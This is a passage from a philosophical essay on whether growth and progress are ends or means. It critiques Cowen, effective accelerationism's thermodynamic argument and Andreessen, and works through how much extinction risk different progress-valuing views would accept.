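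The ecological economist Herman Daly made a harsher charge in *Growthism* (Resilience, 2019). By "growthism" he meant the belief that growth solves every problem without cost, or at least that every solution requires it. Daly agreed that it is better to be richer than poorer, but he denied that growth in rich countries was still making people richer.

He starts from the fact that the economy is part of a finite natural world. Sensible people satisfy their most urgent wants first, so each further expansion of the economy brings a smaller benefit. Each expansion also takes over more of nature, and each loss of nature does more harm than the last. Eventually the harm from further expansion exceeds the benefit, and growth beyond that point is "uneconomic". Suppose a new industry produces $100 billion of goods and does $120 billion of damage to rivers and wildlife that nobody owns or sells. GDP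 rises by $100 billion even though people are $20 billion worse off.

This shows that an economy can be too big, but not that any actual economy is. Better technology can raise the limit by letting people produce more with less damage. Daly believed that many rich countries had already passed the limit, though he found the general argument more convincing than the measurements. He wrote that someone who has jumped out of an aeroplane needs a parachute more than an altimeter. The comparison assumes that rich countries have already passed the limit, which is the point in dispute.

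Defenders of growth reply that although GDP leaves things out, income rises along with health, freedom and leisure. In *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), the economist Tyler Cowen adds that richer societies are more creative and have kinder, more tolerant workplaces. He also thinks that happiness surveys understate the benefits of wealth. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), he mentions that Kenyans have told pollsters they are fairly happy with their health care, probably because they are used to a lower standard. Surveys also leave out people who died because the medicine they needed had not yet been invented.

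This is a good reply where people are poor, and Daly accepted that growth there can justify large sacrifices. It is weaker for rich countries. Economists still dispute whether growth makes a whole nation happier over time, but Marglin reports that they generally agree that each extra amount of income adds less to happiness than the one before. Anyone who makes this reply is also defending growth by pointing to other things that come with it, and so is treating growth as a means to those things or a sign of them.

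### Three ministers who want growth

Three finance ministers might always choose the policy they expect to produce the most growth, but for different reasons. Hilda values growth for itself. Paul follows a rule of promoting growth because he thinks countries do better when ministers stick to that rule than when they judge each case afresh. Mina wants people to live well and uses growth to measure whether they do. Their budgets could be identical for years, so to tell the ministers apart we have to ask what would make each of them stop wanting growth.

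The warehouse example that distinguished Ruth from Oscar also applies to Hilda. If she were offered a country that would not grow at all, but whose people would be as healthy, free and leisured as growth would have made them, she would turn it down. No fact about what growth does for people would change her mind completely. She would have to be convinced that growth is not worth wanting for itself, or that something else matters more.

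Mina accepts the offer at once. She also ignores growth when direct evidence contradicts it. If income rose by 3% in a year when people died younger and worked longer hours, she would treat the 3% as a misleading measure of how well people live. With good enough statistics on health and leisure, she might stop using GDP altogether.

Paul is harder to identify because, like Hilda, he keeps supporting growth even when a particular policy looks harmful. He thinks ministers who allow exceptions allow too many, usually for whoever complains loudest. One bad case will not change his mind but, unlike Hilda, he could abandon the rule of always supporting growth if, for example, countries that had followed it for fifty years were worse off than similar countries that had followed a different one. He should also hesitate, as Hilda would not, when a case is so unusual that nobody could have considered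 it when deciding that the rule worked.

Paul could also come to think as Hilda does. His rule works best if he does not keep asking what it is for, so after twenty years he may have forgotten its purpose.

### The argument of *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) is a good test case because at first sight he could be any of the three. He wants society to hold on to two commitments, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights, and nearly all of the book is about growth.

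Cowen begins with aggregation, the problem of how to judge a policy that makes some people better off and others worse off. Economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. But Cowen thinks the comparison is fairly easy when one society is much wealthier than another, because life in the wealthier one is better for virtually everyone. Nearly everybody would be better off in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in Denmark now than in Denmark in 1930. If the much wealthier society is better, we can endorse the choices that lead to it, namely those that raise the rate of sustainable growth.

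Small differences in that rate become large ones because growth compounds. If two economies start with equal incomes and one grows two percentage points faster, its income will be about three times the other's after 55.5 years (1.02⁵⁵·⁵ ≈ 3). A one-point difference over 120 years gives a factor of about 3.3. According to Cowen, if the United States had grown one point more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been only as well off as Mexicans.

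Most of these gains go to people in the future, so the argument also depends on how much those people count. Cowen says we should not discount well-being just because it is in the distant future. Firms may discount money, since a dollar invested today will be worth more later, but a person's pain does not matter less because it happens in a later century. In *Book notes*, a reader's summary of a version that Cowen put online in 2017, mbkamdar notes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 39 billion deaths 500 years from now.

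Cowen proposes maximising "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP as it stands. Wealth Plus also takes account of leisure, unpaid work at home and the state of the environment. He lets rights limit this pursuit, so a government may not torture or murder innocent people to raise the growth rate. According to the summary, these rights are "semi-absolute", and despite them we would probably kill a baby if that were the only way to stop aliens from destroying the Earth.

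Much of this sounds like Hilda. The summary tells policymakers to give less attention to values other than growth, with rights as the only exception. But Cowen's reasons differ from hers. He calls himself a pluralist, meaning he thinks many different things are good, including truth, beauty and justice. He favours growth so strongly because it brings more of nearly all of them. The summary describes well-being as an end and wealth as a "conduit" to it and to other values.

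Cowen also thinks his argument is weakest if progress does not last, because enduring benefits would then be an illusion. Hilda would still welcome a boom before the collapse. By this test Cowen is closest to Paul, and in the interview with Conversations with Tyler he defends growth as a rule, with "very high costs" for anyone who departs from it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why he needed a rule at all, since if departures harmed the future so much, a person judging case by case would refuse them too. Cowen agreed that the two approaches might well coincide. If so, there is little reason to follow the rule for its own sake, and it should give way in any case where pursuing growth endangers the future.

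The definition of Wealth Plus is also open to doubt. *The Elusive Common Good*, a review in Comment, complains that it keeps changing as Cowen adds to it. *Stubborn Attachments*, a review from the Cato Institute, doubts that people could ever agree on what it includes. If Wealth Plus includes everything good, maximising it just means doing as much good as possible, but if it leaves some good things out, it can rise while they get worse. Cowen can fairly answer that when one society is several times richer than another, almost any sensible definition will rank them the same way. This answer works for large differences between societies that both exist.

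### Callard on replacing people

The philosopher Agnes Callard, replying to Cowen in a 2019 symposium, thought his argument took a strange direction. He starts from the radical idea that everyone who will ever live counts equally, and concludes that people should work hard, be loyal to their families and look after their institutions. Callard summarized this as "As you were!" and argued that, since we know so little about the distant future, an extreme concern for it leaves us doing roughly what we did before. Cowen protested that he was more radical than that, because he wanted governments to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young.

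Callard found this the least persuasive part of the book. Cowen supports it partly by suggesting that when one person dies and another is born, the new life makes up for some of the value lost. In Callard's account, he compares people to houses. If nobody should spend $1 million repairing a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild, perhaps nobody should spend $4 million saving a person when a new one costs $10,000. Cowen does not go that far, but he thinks replaceability should count for something. Callard answered that human beings, unlike houses, cannot replace one another. In her view, a person has, in Kant's words, "a dignity, rather than a price", and pleasures and pains matter because the people who feel them matter.

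If she is right, anyone who treats people as replaceable for the sake of growth has confused the end with the means. Cowen replied that if lives cannot be compared, nobody can rank one society above another, and if they can, compound growth determines the ranking. But his own comparison of Denmark with Burkina Faso relied only on the claim that nearly everyone would live better in Denmark, which doesn't require assigning a value to anyone's life.

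Callard suggested that governments could ask how much care they owe each person. She does this with her students, for whom she will read a one-page outline but not a full draft. She bases that limit on what she thinks she owes each student, not on whether her time would do more good elsewhere. A health minister would still have to decide where to set the limit, and Callard admits that working out her own has taken trial and error. Her objection is strongest when growth leads to some people's deaths, because a richer future cannot compensate them.

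### Where growth stops being a guide

A proxy is reliable only under conditions where it changes with the thing it measures. A mercury thermometer works at kitchen temperatures, but mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and the thermometer is useless below that. No number of tests in a kitchen would reveal this limit.

The evidence that growth goes with better lives comes from societies that continued to exist. South Koreans in the early 1960s were as poor as people in much of sub-Saharan Africa, and they lived to spend their rising incomes on doctors and schools. This evidence doesn't cover a technology that might kill everyone, which could raise output every year until it did so. Cowen recognises this limit. He includes sustainability in his rule, says that his arguments apply best "within current economic growth trajectories", and, when asked about gambling with civilization, gives special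 weight to the harm of extinction.

So if the engineers from the opening example asked Paul and Mina whether to switch on their technology, neither could answer by pointing to the record of growth. Paul adopted his rule for choices that leave a country in place to benefit. Mina would have to set her measure aside and estimate directly how many years of good life the technology would add if it worked and how many it would take away if it failed.

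## The claim that physics makes growth the goal

The record of growth covers a few centuries of human history, but the laws of physics apply everywhere. If those laws made growth the goal, Oscar could defend growth without finding anything good in understanding or achievement. He could say that a growing civilization is doing what matter naturally does, and that anyone who wants to slow it down is working against the laws of physics.

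Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that argues roughly this. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, founded it under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and its name is a response to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who worry about AI. Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gives a long list of quick points, and the central ones make an argument in four steps:

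1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more of it.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are examples of this tendency.
3. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilizations, which capture more energy.
4. We should help this process along.

Dissipating energy means turning it from a form that can do work, such as sunlight or petrol, into heat too spread out to be of much use. Physicists call energy that can do work "free energy".

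### What Jeremy England's theory predicts

The claim about matter comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who named the tendency dissipative adaptation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles whose surroundings stay at a fixed temperature while an outside force keeps doing work on them. They ask which of two arrangements, A or B, the particles are more likely to reach in a given time. In simplified notation, their answer is

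ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P is the probability of reaching an arrangement, and each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic versions an arrangement has, so disorder makes an outcome more likely. R is the probability of the same change happening in reverse, which is higher when there are few barriers. Ψ is the average heat the particles give off while reaching the arrangement, relative to the temperature, and Φ is a penalty for how much that heat varies.

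If forming A gives off 5 units more heat than forming B and nothing else differs, A is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as B. But if B is also more disordered, with e¹⁰ times as many microscopic versions, the sum is 5 − 10 = −5, and B is about 148 times as likely as A. So dissipation improves an arrangement's chances only if other things are equal. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing average dissipation alone need not lead to a likely outcome.

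They illustrate the mechanism with a particle that can hop left or right over two equal barriers. An outside force makes the left barrier and the resting place behind it rise and fall together, so hopping back is always as hard as it would be without the force. The particle usually hops left when the barrier is low. The resting place is low then too, so the particle drops into it and gives off heat. If each barrier is ten times the thermal energy and the left one swings by half its height, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right.

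This is real physics, and people find it exciting because it makes no mention of genes or natural selection. But Ψ counts the heat that particles give off *while an arrangement forms*, and the finished arrangement need not absorb more energy than the earlier ones did. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) cites a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which the particles absorbed a lot of work on the way to states that were worse at absorbing it. It also notes that a path can be much likelier than its own reverse without being likelier than other paths from the same start. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls dissipative adaptation a hypothesis. A civilization that grew forever would have to keep absorbing more energy, and England's formula does not guarantee that.

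### From molecules to markets

The claim that life is an example has some support. Perunov and colleagues argue that their account and Darwin's become the same when matter can copy itself, because copying must give off some heat.

They don't describe markets. Firms compete for profit, which they can raise by using less energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that a business which does the same work with less energy will outcompete its rivals. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast Manifold, Verdon himself admired the fact that very clever people run on about 20 watts while AI models need vastly more. Both examples suggest that competition rewards getting more out of energy, which is different from using more of it. Cheaper production may lead people to buy so much more that total energy use rises anyway, but an economist would have to check that industry by industry.

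### Whether the universe favours civilizations

England's formula applies only where an outside force supplies energy. The Sun supplies energy to the Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies energy to it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of e/acc's physics, concludes that the theory therefore does not apply to the universe as a whole.

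Even on Earth, the formula does not single out life. The critique compares a tree in sunlight with a patch of bare soil. The tree turns some of the light into sugar and later burns the sugar, while the soil warms up, but nearly all the energy ends up as heat either way. Mercury is smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates about as much solar energy in total, yet nothing lives there. To explain why Earth has life and Mercury doesn't, we would have to study chemistry and temperature in detail, as biologists did before England's work.

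Entropy is roughly the disorder that comes with dissipated heat. If the aim were to produce as much of it as possible, civilization would be a poor means. Black holes contain far more entropy than all the stars. According to the critique's calculation, throwing a supply of bacterial food into a black hole would create more entropy than letting bacteria grow on it.

Verdon can fairly reply that he wants civilization to capture free energy and use it for upkeep and growth, not waste it. But England's formula includes only the heat given off and how much it varies. It doesn't include whether the energy did something useful, such as running a library, before it became heat. So Verdon can make his goal more attractive only by relying less on the physics that was supposed to support it.

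### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all these objections fail and the universe does favour growing civilizations, it would not follow that we should promote growth. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume remarked that moral writers begin with what is the case and then, without explanation, start telling people what they ought to do. Most people who make New Year's resolutions break them by spring, for example, but that doesn't mean they ought to. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* makes this objection to Verdon.

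Adding the premise that we should promote whatever the universe tends towards would close the gap and make the argument valid. But this premise is a moral claim, and no experiment on heat supports it. It is also hard to believe. For most of history, the natural tendency was for a large share of children to die before they grew up, and parents were right to fight it. A reader commenting on Jezos imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to feed younger organisms.

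The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had made a similar argument from evolution in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), claiming that conduct becomes better as it becomes more evolved. Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* that "more evolved" and "better" are different ideas, and that a theory of what causes species to change does not show whether the change is good. "Fittest" only means fittest to survive, and the biologist Thomas Huxley had already pointed out that if the climate grew cold enough, the fittest living things might be lichens.

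Moore also noticed that Spencer did not rely on evolution alone. Spencer argued that life is worth having because it brings more pleasure than pain, which made evolution at most a guide to where pleasure could be found.

Verdon does much the same. On Manifold he says that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and he prefers to measure progress by the capture of free energy. Yet he recommends AI because it could lengthen and improve lives, and he defends spreading it widely because this would prevent wars and save lives, which are Ruth's reasons. If suffering does not count because it is missing from the equations of physics, goodness should not count either, since it is missing too.

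He compares complaints that e/acc neglects human beings to attacks on Galileo for denying that the Earth is the centre of the universe. But Galileo was correcting a mistake about where the planets are, which people could check with a telescope, whereas no observation can show whether energy matters more than people.

### Why a law of nature would need help

If physics guaranteed growth, no one would need a movement to promote it. The critique of e/acc's physics gives the example of someone thrown out of an aeroplane, who cannot choose whether to obey gravity.

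Verdon told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. In the same interview he said that outcomes would probably have been bad if no one had pushed back against people who fear AI, and that his side had won "at least for now". These claims are compatible if the tendency toward growth is only statistical, or if growth is certain in the long run but people can affect how soon it comes and how much they suffer on the way.

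However, this reply weakens the argument for speed. If a great civilization will arise whatever we do, then slowing down only delays it, and the delay is small compared with the age of the universe. If it might never arise, then physics has not settled the matter, and we need to know which choices make it more likely. Speeding up may not be one of them. A sympathetic essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that many different futures fit the laws of thermodynamics, and that some are much better for people than others.

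### Several goals under one name

It is also unclear what e/acc wants more of. The notes describe free energy, intelligence, consciousness and "utility" as if they would all increase together.

Verdon often measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. A civilization at the first level uses all the energy available on its planet, at the second all the energy of its star, and at the third all the energy of its galaxy. But he also calls the total intelligence of civilization the ultimate good, and calculates it by multiplying the power civilization uses by the intelligence it gets per watt. His company, Extropic, is working on chips that he says will give 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. Suppose a civilization ran entirely on such chips and cut its energy use to a thousandth. It would have ten times as much intelligence as before but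 be much lower on the Kardashev scale, so Verdon would have to decide whether this was progress.

Intelligence can also exist without consciousness. Bostrom describes a "Disneyland with no children", a world full of intelligent machines that experience nothing. Jezos says there is no need to worry about this, because unconscious intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. This would be very important if true, but he gives no evidence for it. An unconscious machine that did the same work with less energy would seem to have the advantage.

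The essay that the Foundation for American Innovation republished points out that energy has "utility" only for somebody's purposes. Machines might rearrange the whole solar system into one intricate crystal, and we could still ask what it was for. In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" that told people not to waste free energy but to make the best use of it. The advice is sensible, but it runs into the same difficulty, because we need to know what is good before we can tell which use is best.

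In 2026 Verdon put more weight on another goal, persistence. He told Hsu that every system tries to maximize how long it lasts, and has to become smarter to predict a more complicated world. But bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years without becoming noticeably smarter. Verdon also regards pleasure and pain as unreliable estimates of our chances of lasting, so he would rather aim at lasting itself. But a patient having a tooth out has good reason to want an anaesthetic despite being in no danger of dying.

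Still, e/acc's best argument is the one from persistence. Verdon's slogan, "accelerate or die", can be read as advice to people who already want their civilization to survive. On that reading, it doesn't try to derive an "ought" from physics, because its readers already have the goal. But it also makes growth a means to survival, so anyone who accepts it should want to know how a particular technology affects the odds of survival, and should reject the technology if it lowers them.

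Other people who start from thermodynamics disagree about the answer. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls the accelerationist path fragile. A superintelligent AI might calculate safety margins for a civilization running close to the limits of its planet, but it would base them on past data, and the civilization would have little slack left for a surprise. The same paper considers stagnation fatally fragile too, so it offers no comfort to people who want to stop. (Verdon is also indifferent to whether the minds that persist are biological, which raises separate questions.)

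### Markets, planners and variety

Much of what e/acc supporters say does not depend on the argument from physics. Jezos argues that central planners cannot collect enough information to control a complicated society, that their models of it are too simple, and that a system with one centre fails when somebody corrupts the centre. Ruth could agree with all three points.

One of his arguments uses the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. For example, if the numbers of three equally common kinds of bakery grow each year by factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the average factor is 1.0. After a year the fastest-growing kind has a larger share of the market, and the average rises to about 1.007. With factors of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it would rise to about 1.17. A government that made every bakery use the same recipe would prevent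 this improvement.

The example works because bakeries fail one at a time and the rest of the town carries on. If one kind of bakery could blow up the town, variety would be much less attractive. Hsu raised a similar objection with Verdon, suggesting that his opponents would accept as much variety as possible if the risk of disaster for humans were very low. Verdon replied that this isn't possible, because disruptive inventions come from the same rare extremes as disasters. Some rules that prevent disasters may also block useful inventions, but a ban on growing smallpox in garages does not stop anyone from inventing a better battery.

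Verdon used to favour complete decentralization, but now thinks some balance is necessary, with a central authority making a few broad choices, as a central bank does when it sets an interest rate. He still thinks it is best not to regulate AI for now. He also argues that people who dwell on AI disasters make them more likely, because people steer towards what they expect. This can happen, but worrying about a disaster often makes it less likely, as when chemists who worried about the ozone layer in the 1970s helped to save it.

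### Andreessen's manifesto

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mostly values growth as a means to other goods, although he names Beff Jezos among the manifesto's patron saints and many readers treat the two men as holding one view. He says that everything good is downstream of growth, which is praise for growth's results. He defends markets because they lift people out of poverty, and AI because it could save lives, and he calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented a form of murder. He wants energy and intelligence to drive each other upwards without limit, but mainly for the sake of abundance, which he thinks leaves people freer to choose how to live. He also insists that technology and markets work for human beings.

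A few passages in Andreessen's manifesto sound more like Oscar. He celebrates ambition, adventure and the conquest of nature, and he adapts lines the Italian Futurists wrote in 1909 about beauty existing only in struggle. If he means this literally, he thinks striving is good in itself, which is a version of the view that achievement is good in itself. But the manifesto describes people striving, so these passages don't support growth that leaves people out.

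*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes several of these claims to effective accelerationism, and objects most to its faith that markets will guide technology well. This is a dispute about means. Evidence about how markets handle dangerous products could help settle it, but could not settle whether energy use is good in itself.

### Criticism from other friends of progress

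Some of the most useful criticism comes from people who want faster progress. Jason Crawford, founder of the pro-progress organization Roots of Progress, wrote in late 2023 that he loved the movement's boldness but found little in it beyond memes and a mood. He thought anyone making a serious case for progress had to answer hard questions about risk and governance. Above all, he argued that safety is part of progress and that people achieve it through engineering and good institutions. He thought one of the best things about an advanced future would be that random catastrophes no longer killed people.

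If Crawford is right, a reactor that produces the same power with fewer accidents is more advanced, and an engineer who spends ten years making it safer has not held back progress. Those ten years of work would not move a civilization up the Kardashev scale. Crawford's view fits easily with Ruth's reasons. Oscar can accept it too, if he values what people learn to do and not only how fast they do it.

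Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had a related complaint about Andreessen. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that the direction of technology matters as well as the amount, and that firms pursuing profit will not automatically find the best direction. His argument applies even more strongly to a goal measured in watts, because a watt that powers a vaccine factory counts the same as a watt that powers a bioweapons laboratory.

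In a podcast episode presented in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, would speed up technology more carefully to avoid concentrating power or losing control. Verdon also fears concentrated power, but they differ more over how dangerous AI is. Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at zero or close to it. If he is right, he does not need thermodynamics to justify going fast, because the medicines alone would be enough reason for Ruth to vote with him.

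## How much risk a terminal value in progress allows

Verdon thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, so he never has to say how large a chance he would accept. Oscar does have to, because in the opening example the technology kills everyone with probability p, and p may not be small. The largest p he can accept depends on exactly what he values about progress. It can be as low as 0 or as high as 90% under versions of his view that sound much alike.

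### The rule

Let V0 be the value of leaving the technology off, V1 the value of switching it on if it works, and Vf the value of switching it on if it fails. On expected value, Oscar should accept the gamble if

(1 − p)V1 + pVf ≥ V0

Solving for p gives

p ≤ (V1 − V0) / (V1 − Vf)

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk. Its numerator is the value of success minus the value of the careful course, and its denominator is the value of success minus the value of failure. In the opening example, it was 25/125, or 20%.

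The formula applies when V1 > V0 > Vf. If success is no better than leaving the technology off, the numerator is zero or negative, and no risk of a worse outcome is worth taking. If success is better and failure is at least as good as leaving it off, Oscar should accept any risk, even certain failure. Failure can meet this condition even if it kills everyone, for someone who values something other than people.

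Adding the same amount to all three values changes nothing, so Oscar doesn't need to assign a value to past discoveries, as long as they are worth the same to him whatever happens next.

### One example, three answers

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a technological ceiling, a point at which people have nearly every useful capability that physics allows. They reach it in 1,000 years on the careful path and in 100 on the fast path, with steady progress until then. On both paths civilization lasts another million years unless the technology fails, in which case everyone dies at once and progress ends. The careful path has no risk of its own.

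| What Oscar values | V0 (careful) | V1 (fast, works) | Vf (fast, fails) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far progress finally gets | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Years spent at the ceiling | 999,000 | 999,900 | 0 | about 0.09% |
| The advance made in the next century | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

If Oscar cares about how far progress finally gets, both paths end at the ceiling, so he has no reason to accept any risk of extinction to go faster. If he cares about how long civilization spends at the ceiling, the fast path gives 900 more years there, out of 999,900, so he can accept a risk of up to about one in 1,100. If he cares only about the advance made in the next hundred years, the careful path gives him a tenth of what the fast one would, so he can accept a risk of extinction of up to nine in ten.

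Someone who values progress for its own sake seems to have little reason to hold the last of these views, because a discovery made in 2900 is as much a discovery as one made in 2100. Oscar might want to be alive to see it, but that would be a benefit to people now alive, which is Ruth's kind of reason. He might instead value the speed of progress. But speed added up over time gives total progress, which is the same on both paths. He would need a separate argument that fast progress is worth more than slow progress even when it gets no further.

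The best version of Oscar's view is that he values people discovering things for the first time. If the number of important discoveries is limited, people on the careful path will also make all of them, only later. In that case, Oscar should be among the people most cautious about catastrophic risk.

### What moves the answer

Much of the difference comes from the time horizon. If Oscar counts the advance made in the next 500 years instead of the next 100, his break-even risk falls from 90% to 50%, because the careful path gets halfway to the ceiling in that time. If he counts the next 1,000 years, his break-even risk falls to 0.

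For someone who counts years at the ceiling, the length of the future matters in a similar way. If civilization could last only 2,000 years, the fast path would give 1,900 years at the ceiling and the careful path 1,000, so the break-even risk would be 900/1,900, or 47%. It would fall to about 9% for a future of 10,000 years and to less than one in a million for a billion years. On this measure, people who expect humanity to die out soon anyway should accept much more risk.

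Oscar also has to decide whether past achievements keep their value once nobody is left. Suppose humanity is at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the ceiling, and he cares about the level a century from now. The careful path would take it to 0.55 and the fast path to 1. If the achievements of the dead still count, extinction leaves the level at 0.5, and the break-even risk is 0.45/0.5, or 90%. If they count for nothing without anyone to understand or use them, extinction takes the level to 0, and the break-even risk is 45%.

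This choice matters even more if the disaster comes late. Ten years on the fast path bring as much progress as a century on the careful one. Suppose Oscar counts only the progress made in the next century and thinks achievements still count after everyone is dead. Then he loses nothing by switching on a technology that works well for ten years and then kills everyone. If it works for twenty years first, he should switch it on even if he knows it will kill everyone. He can avoid this conclusion by accepting that progress is worth having only if somebody is there.

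If machines could meet that condition, and they killed everyone and then kept making discoveries, Vf might be as high as V1, and Oscar might accept any risk.

The calculations so far favor the careful path by assuming it is perfectly safe. If it also had a 1% chance of ending in extinction before reaching the ceiling, the Oscar who cares how far progress finally gets would accept a risk of up to 1% on the fast path, since he would be no worse off. The Oscar who counts years at the ceiling would accept about 1.09%. When the risks are this small, the break-even risk calculated for a safe careful path is roughly the *extra* risk he would accept for speed. The careful path might also stall. If it had a 10% chance of stopping for good halfway up, its expected final level would be 0.95, and even the most cautious Oscar could accept a 5% risk to avoid that.

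### Whether there is a ceiling

The answers of 0 and 0.09% both depend on know-how having a ceiling. Suppose it grew by 2% a year forever, and Oscar cared about its level after a million years. A head start of 900 years would make that level 1.02⁹⁰⁰, or about 55 million, times as high. He should then accept any risk below about 99.999998%.

If progress has no limit but adds the same amount every year, the answer depends on what the technology does. A lasting tenfold increase in speed gives a break-even risk of 90%, and a head start of 900 years gives about 0.09%. (The philosopher Toby Ord has studied this difference between advancing progress and speeding it up in more general terms.)

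One reason to expect both paths to end in the same place is the Technological Completion Conjecture, which Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Roughly, the conjecture is that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The order in which they fund research would then affect when they get each capability, but not whether they get it. In other work, Bostrom calls the end state technological maturity.

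Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it. He doesn't think a long list of difficult steps would stop them, because they could take one step at a time. They would have more trouble with a machine so complicated and intolerant of error that they couldn't build it by trial and error or test its parts separately.

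The conjecture does not show that the list of capabilities ever ends. In *This Can't Go On*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky gives the best-known argument that it does end, using a calculation adapted from an earlier blog post. He assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year, which is about how fast income per person in the United States has grown since 1880, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2024). At that rate, the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could reach another large galaxy in that time even at the speed of light. So each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

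Energy would run out sooner if its use kept growing. *Sustainability* (2007) assumes that the world starts out using 17 trillion watts and that this grows by 2% a year. People would then be using all the sunlight that falls on the Earth after 466 years, the Sun's whole output after 1,533, and the Milky Way's after 2,729.

The natural objection is that value doesn't have to use up matter or energy. A good song takes no more atoms than a bad one, so perhaps people could keep making better things from the same materials. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replies by asking readers to imagine a year in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in twelve months, and then to imagine one person for every atom in the galaxy, each enjoying such a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years, and would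 then have to grow another 2% the following year. He admits that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible, but a trend that has lasted only a couple of centuries is a poor reason to expect it.

Expanding into space would not let steady growth continue forever either. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that because nobody can travel faster than light, the space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. In twice the time, people could reach at most eight times as much space, whereas an economy growing by 2% a year would keep doubling every 35 years. Even if people turned the whole galaxy into human beings who each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth of value a year, growth over the next 100,000 years would average only about 0.3% a year. They conclude that the value our decisions can affect is finite, unless current physics is wrong in some fundamental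 way.

*Infinite Growth* (2022) rejects any limit, arguing that growth must be exponential and infinite because nothing less can sustain civilization. But even if civilization needed endless growth, that would not be evidence that endless growth is possible. The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a more careful case in his Nobel lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026). He says that economies can grow through investment, trade, better institutions or new technology, and he distinguishes technology from the first three, which run into diminishing returns. He may well be right about the next few centuries, but Karnofsky's argument is about the next few thousand years.

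Progress may also have a ceiling that is still far off. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) accepts that physical limits will eventually stop growth but finds no plausible way for them to stop it early on, since people use only about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates that better software alone could make AI's computing power a trillion times more effective. Better chips, and enough of them to use all the Sun's energy, could raise the total gain to a factor of about 10³². But fast growth would reach the limits quickly. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. So the fast path's 100 years are not absurd, though both that figure and the careful path's 1,000 years are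 made up.

Most of this evidence concerns output, and Oscar may care more about knowledge. Mathematicians will never run out of theorems, though they may run out of ones worth proving. But suppose worthwhile discoveries continued at a steady rate. People on the careful path would then still be making them a million years from now, so a 900-year head start would again justify a risk of only about 0.09%. On the best version of his view, then, Oscar should be cautious whether or not discoveries run out, unless the technology would permanently speed up discovery.

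### Disasters that civilization survives

Someone who values progress as an end in itself may be cautious about extinction but not about other disasters. Suppose the technology fails, kills several billion people and delays progress by 500 years, and the survivors' descendants then return to the careful path. They would reach the ceiling in 1,500 years instead of 1,000.

If Oscar cares only about how far progress finally gets, the careful path, the fast path and the massacre are equally good to him, whatever the value of p, because all three end at the ceiling. If the fast path also offered him a trivial benefit, such as a slightly better telescope at the end, he should accept a near-certain massacre to get it.

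If Oscar counts years at the ceiling, his break-even risk is still 900/1,400, or about 64%, because the disaster leaves 998,500 of those years. If he counts only the next century's advance, he treats this disaster the same as extinction and accepts a 90% risk of either, since either would stop progress for the whole century.

Bostrom has described a collapse from which civilization recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", in contrast to an existential catastrophe. He then suggested that perhaps we should regard both as unimaginably bad. If Oscar values only progress, he cannot say that about the recoverable collapse. He can worry that the survivors might never rebuild, but Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive without eventually being able to rebuild. Oscar would also be worrying about the wrong thing, because if the chance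 of recovery rose from 90% to 100%, he would stop minding the disaster altogether, though just as many people would have died.

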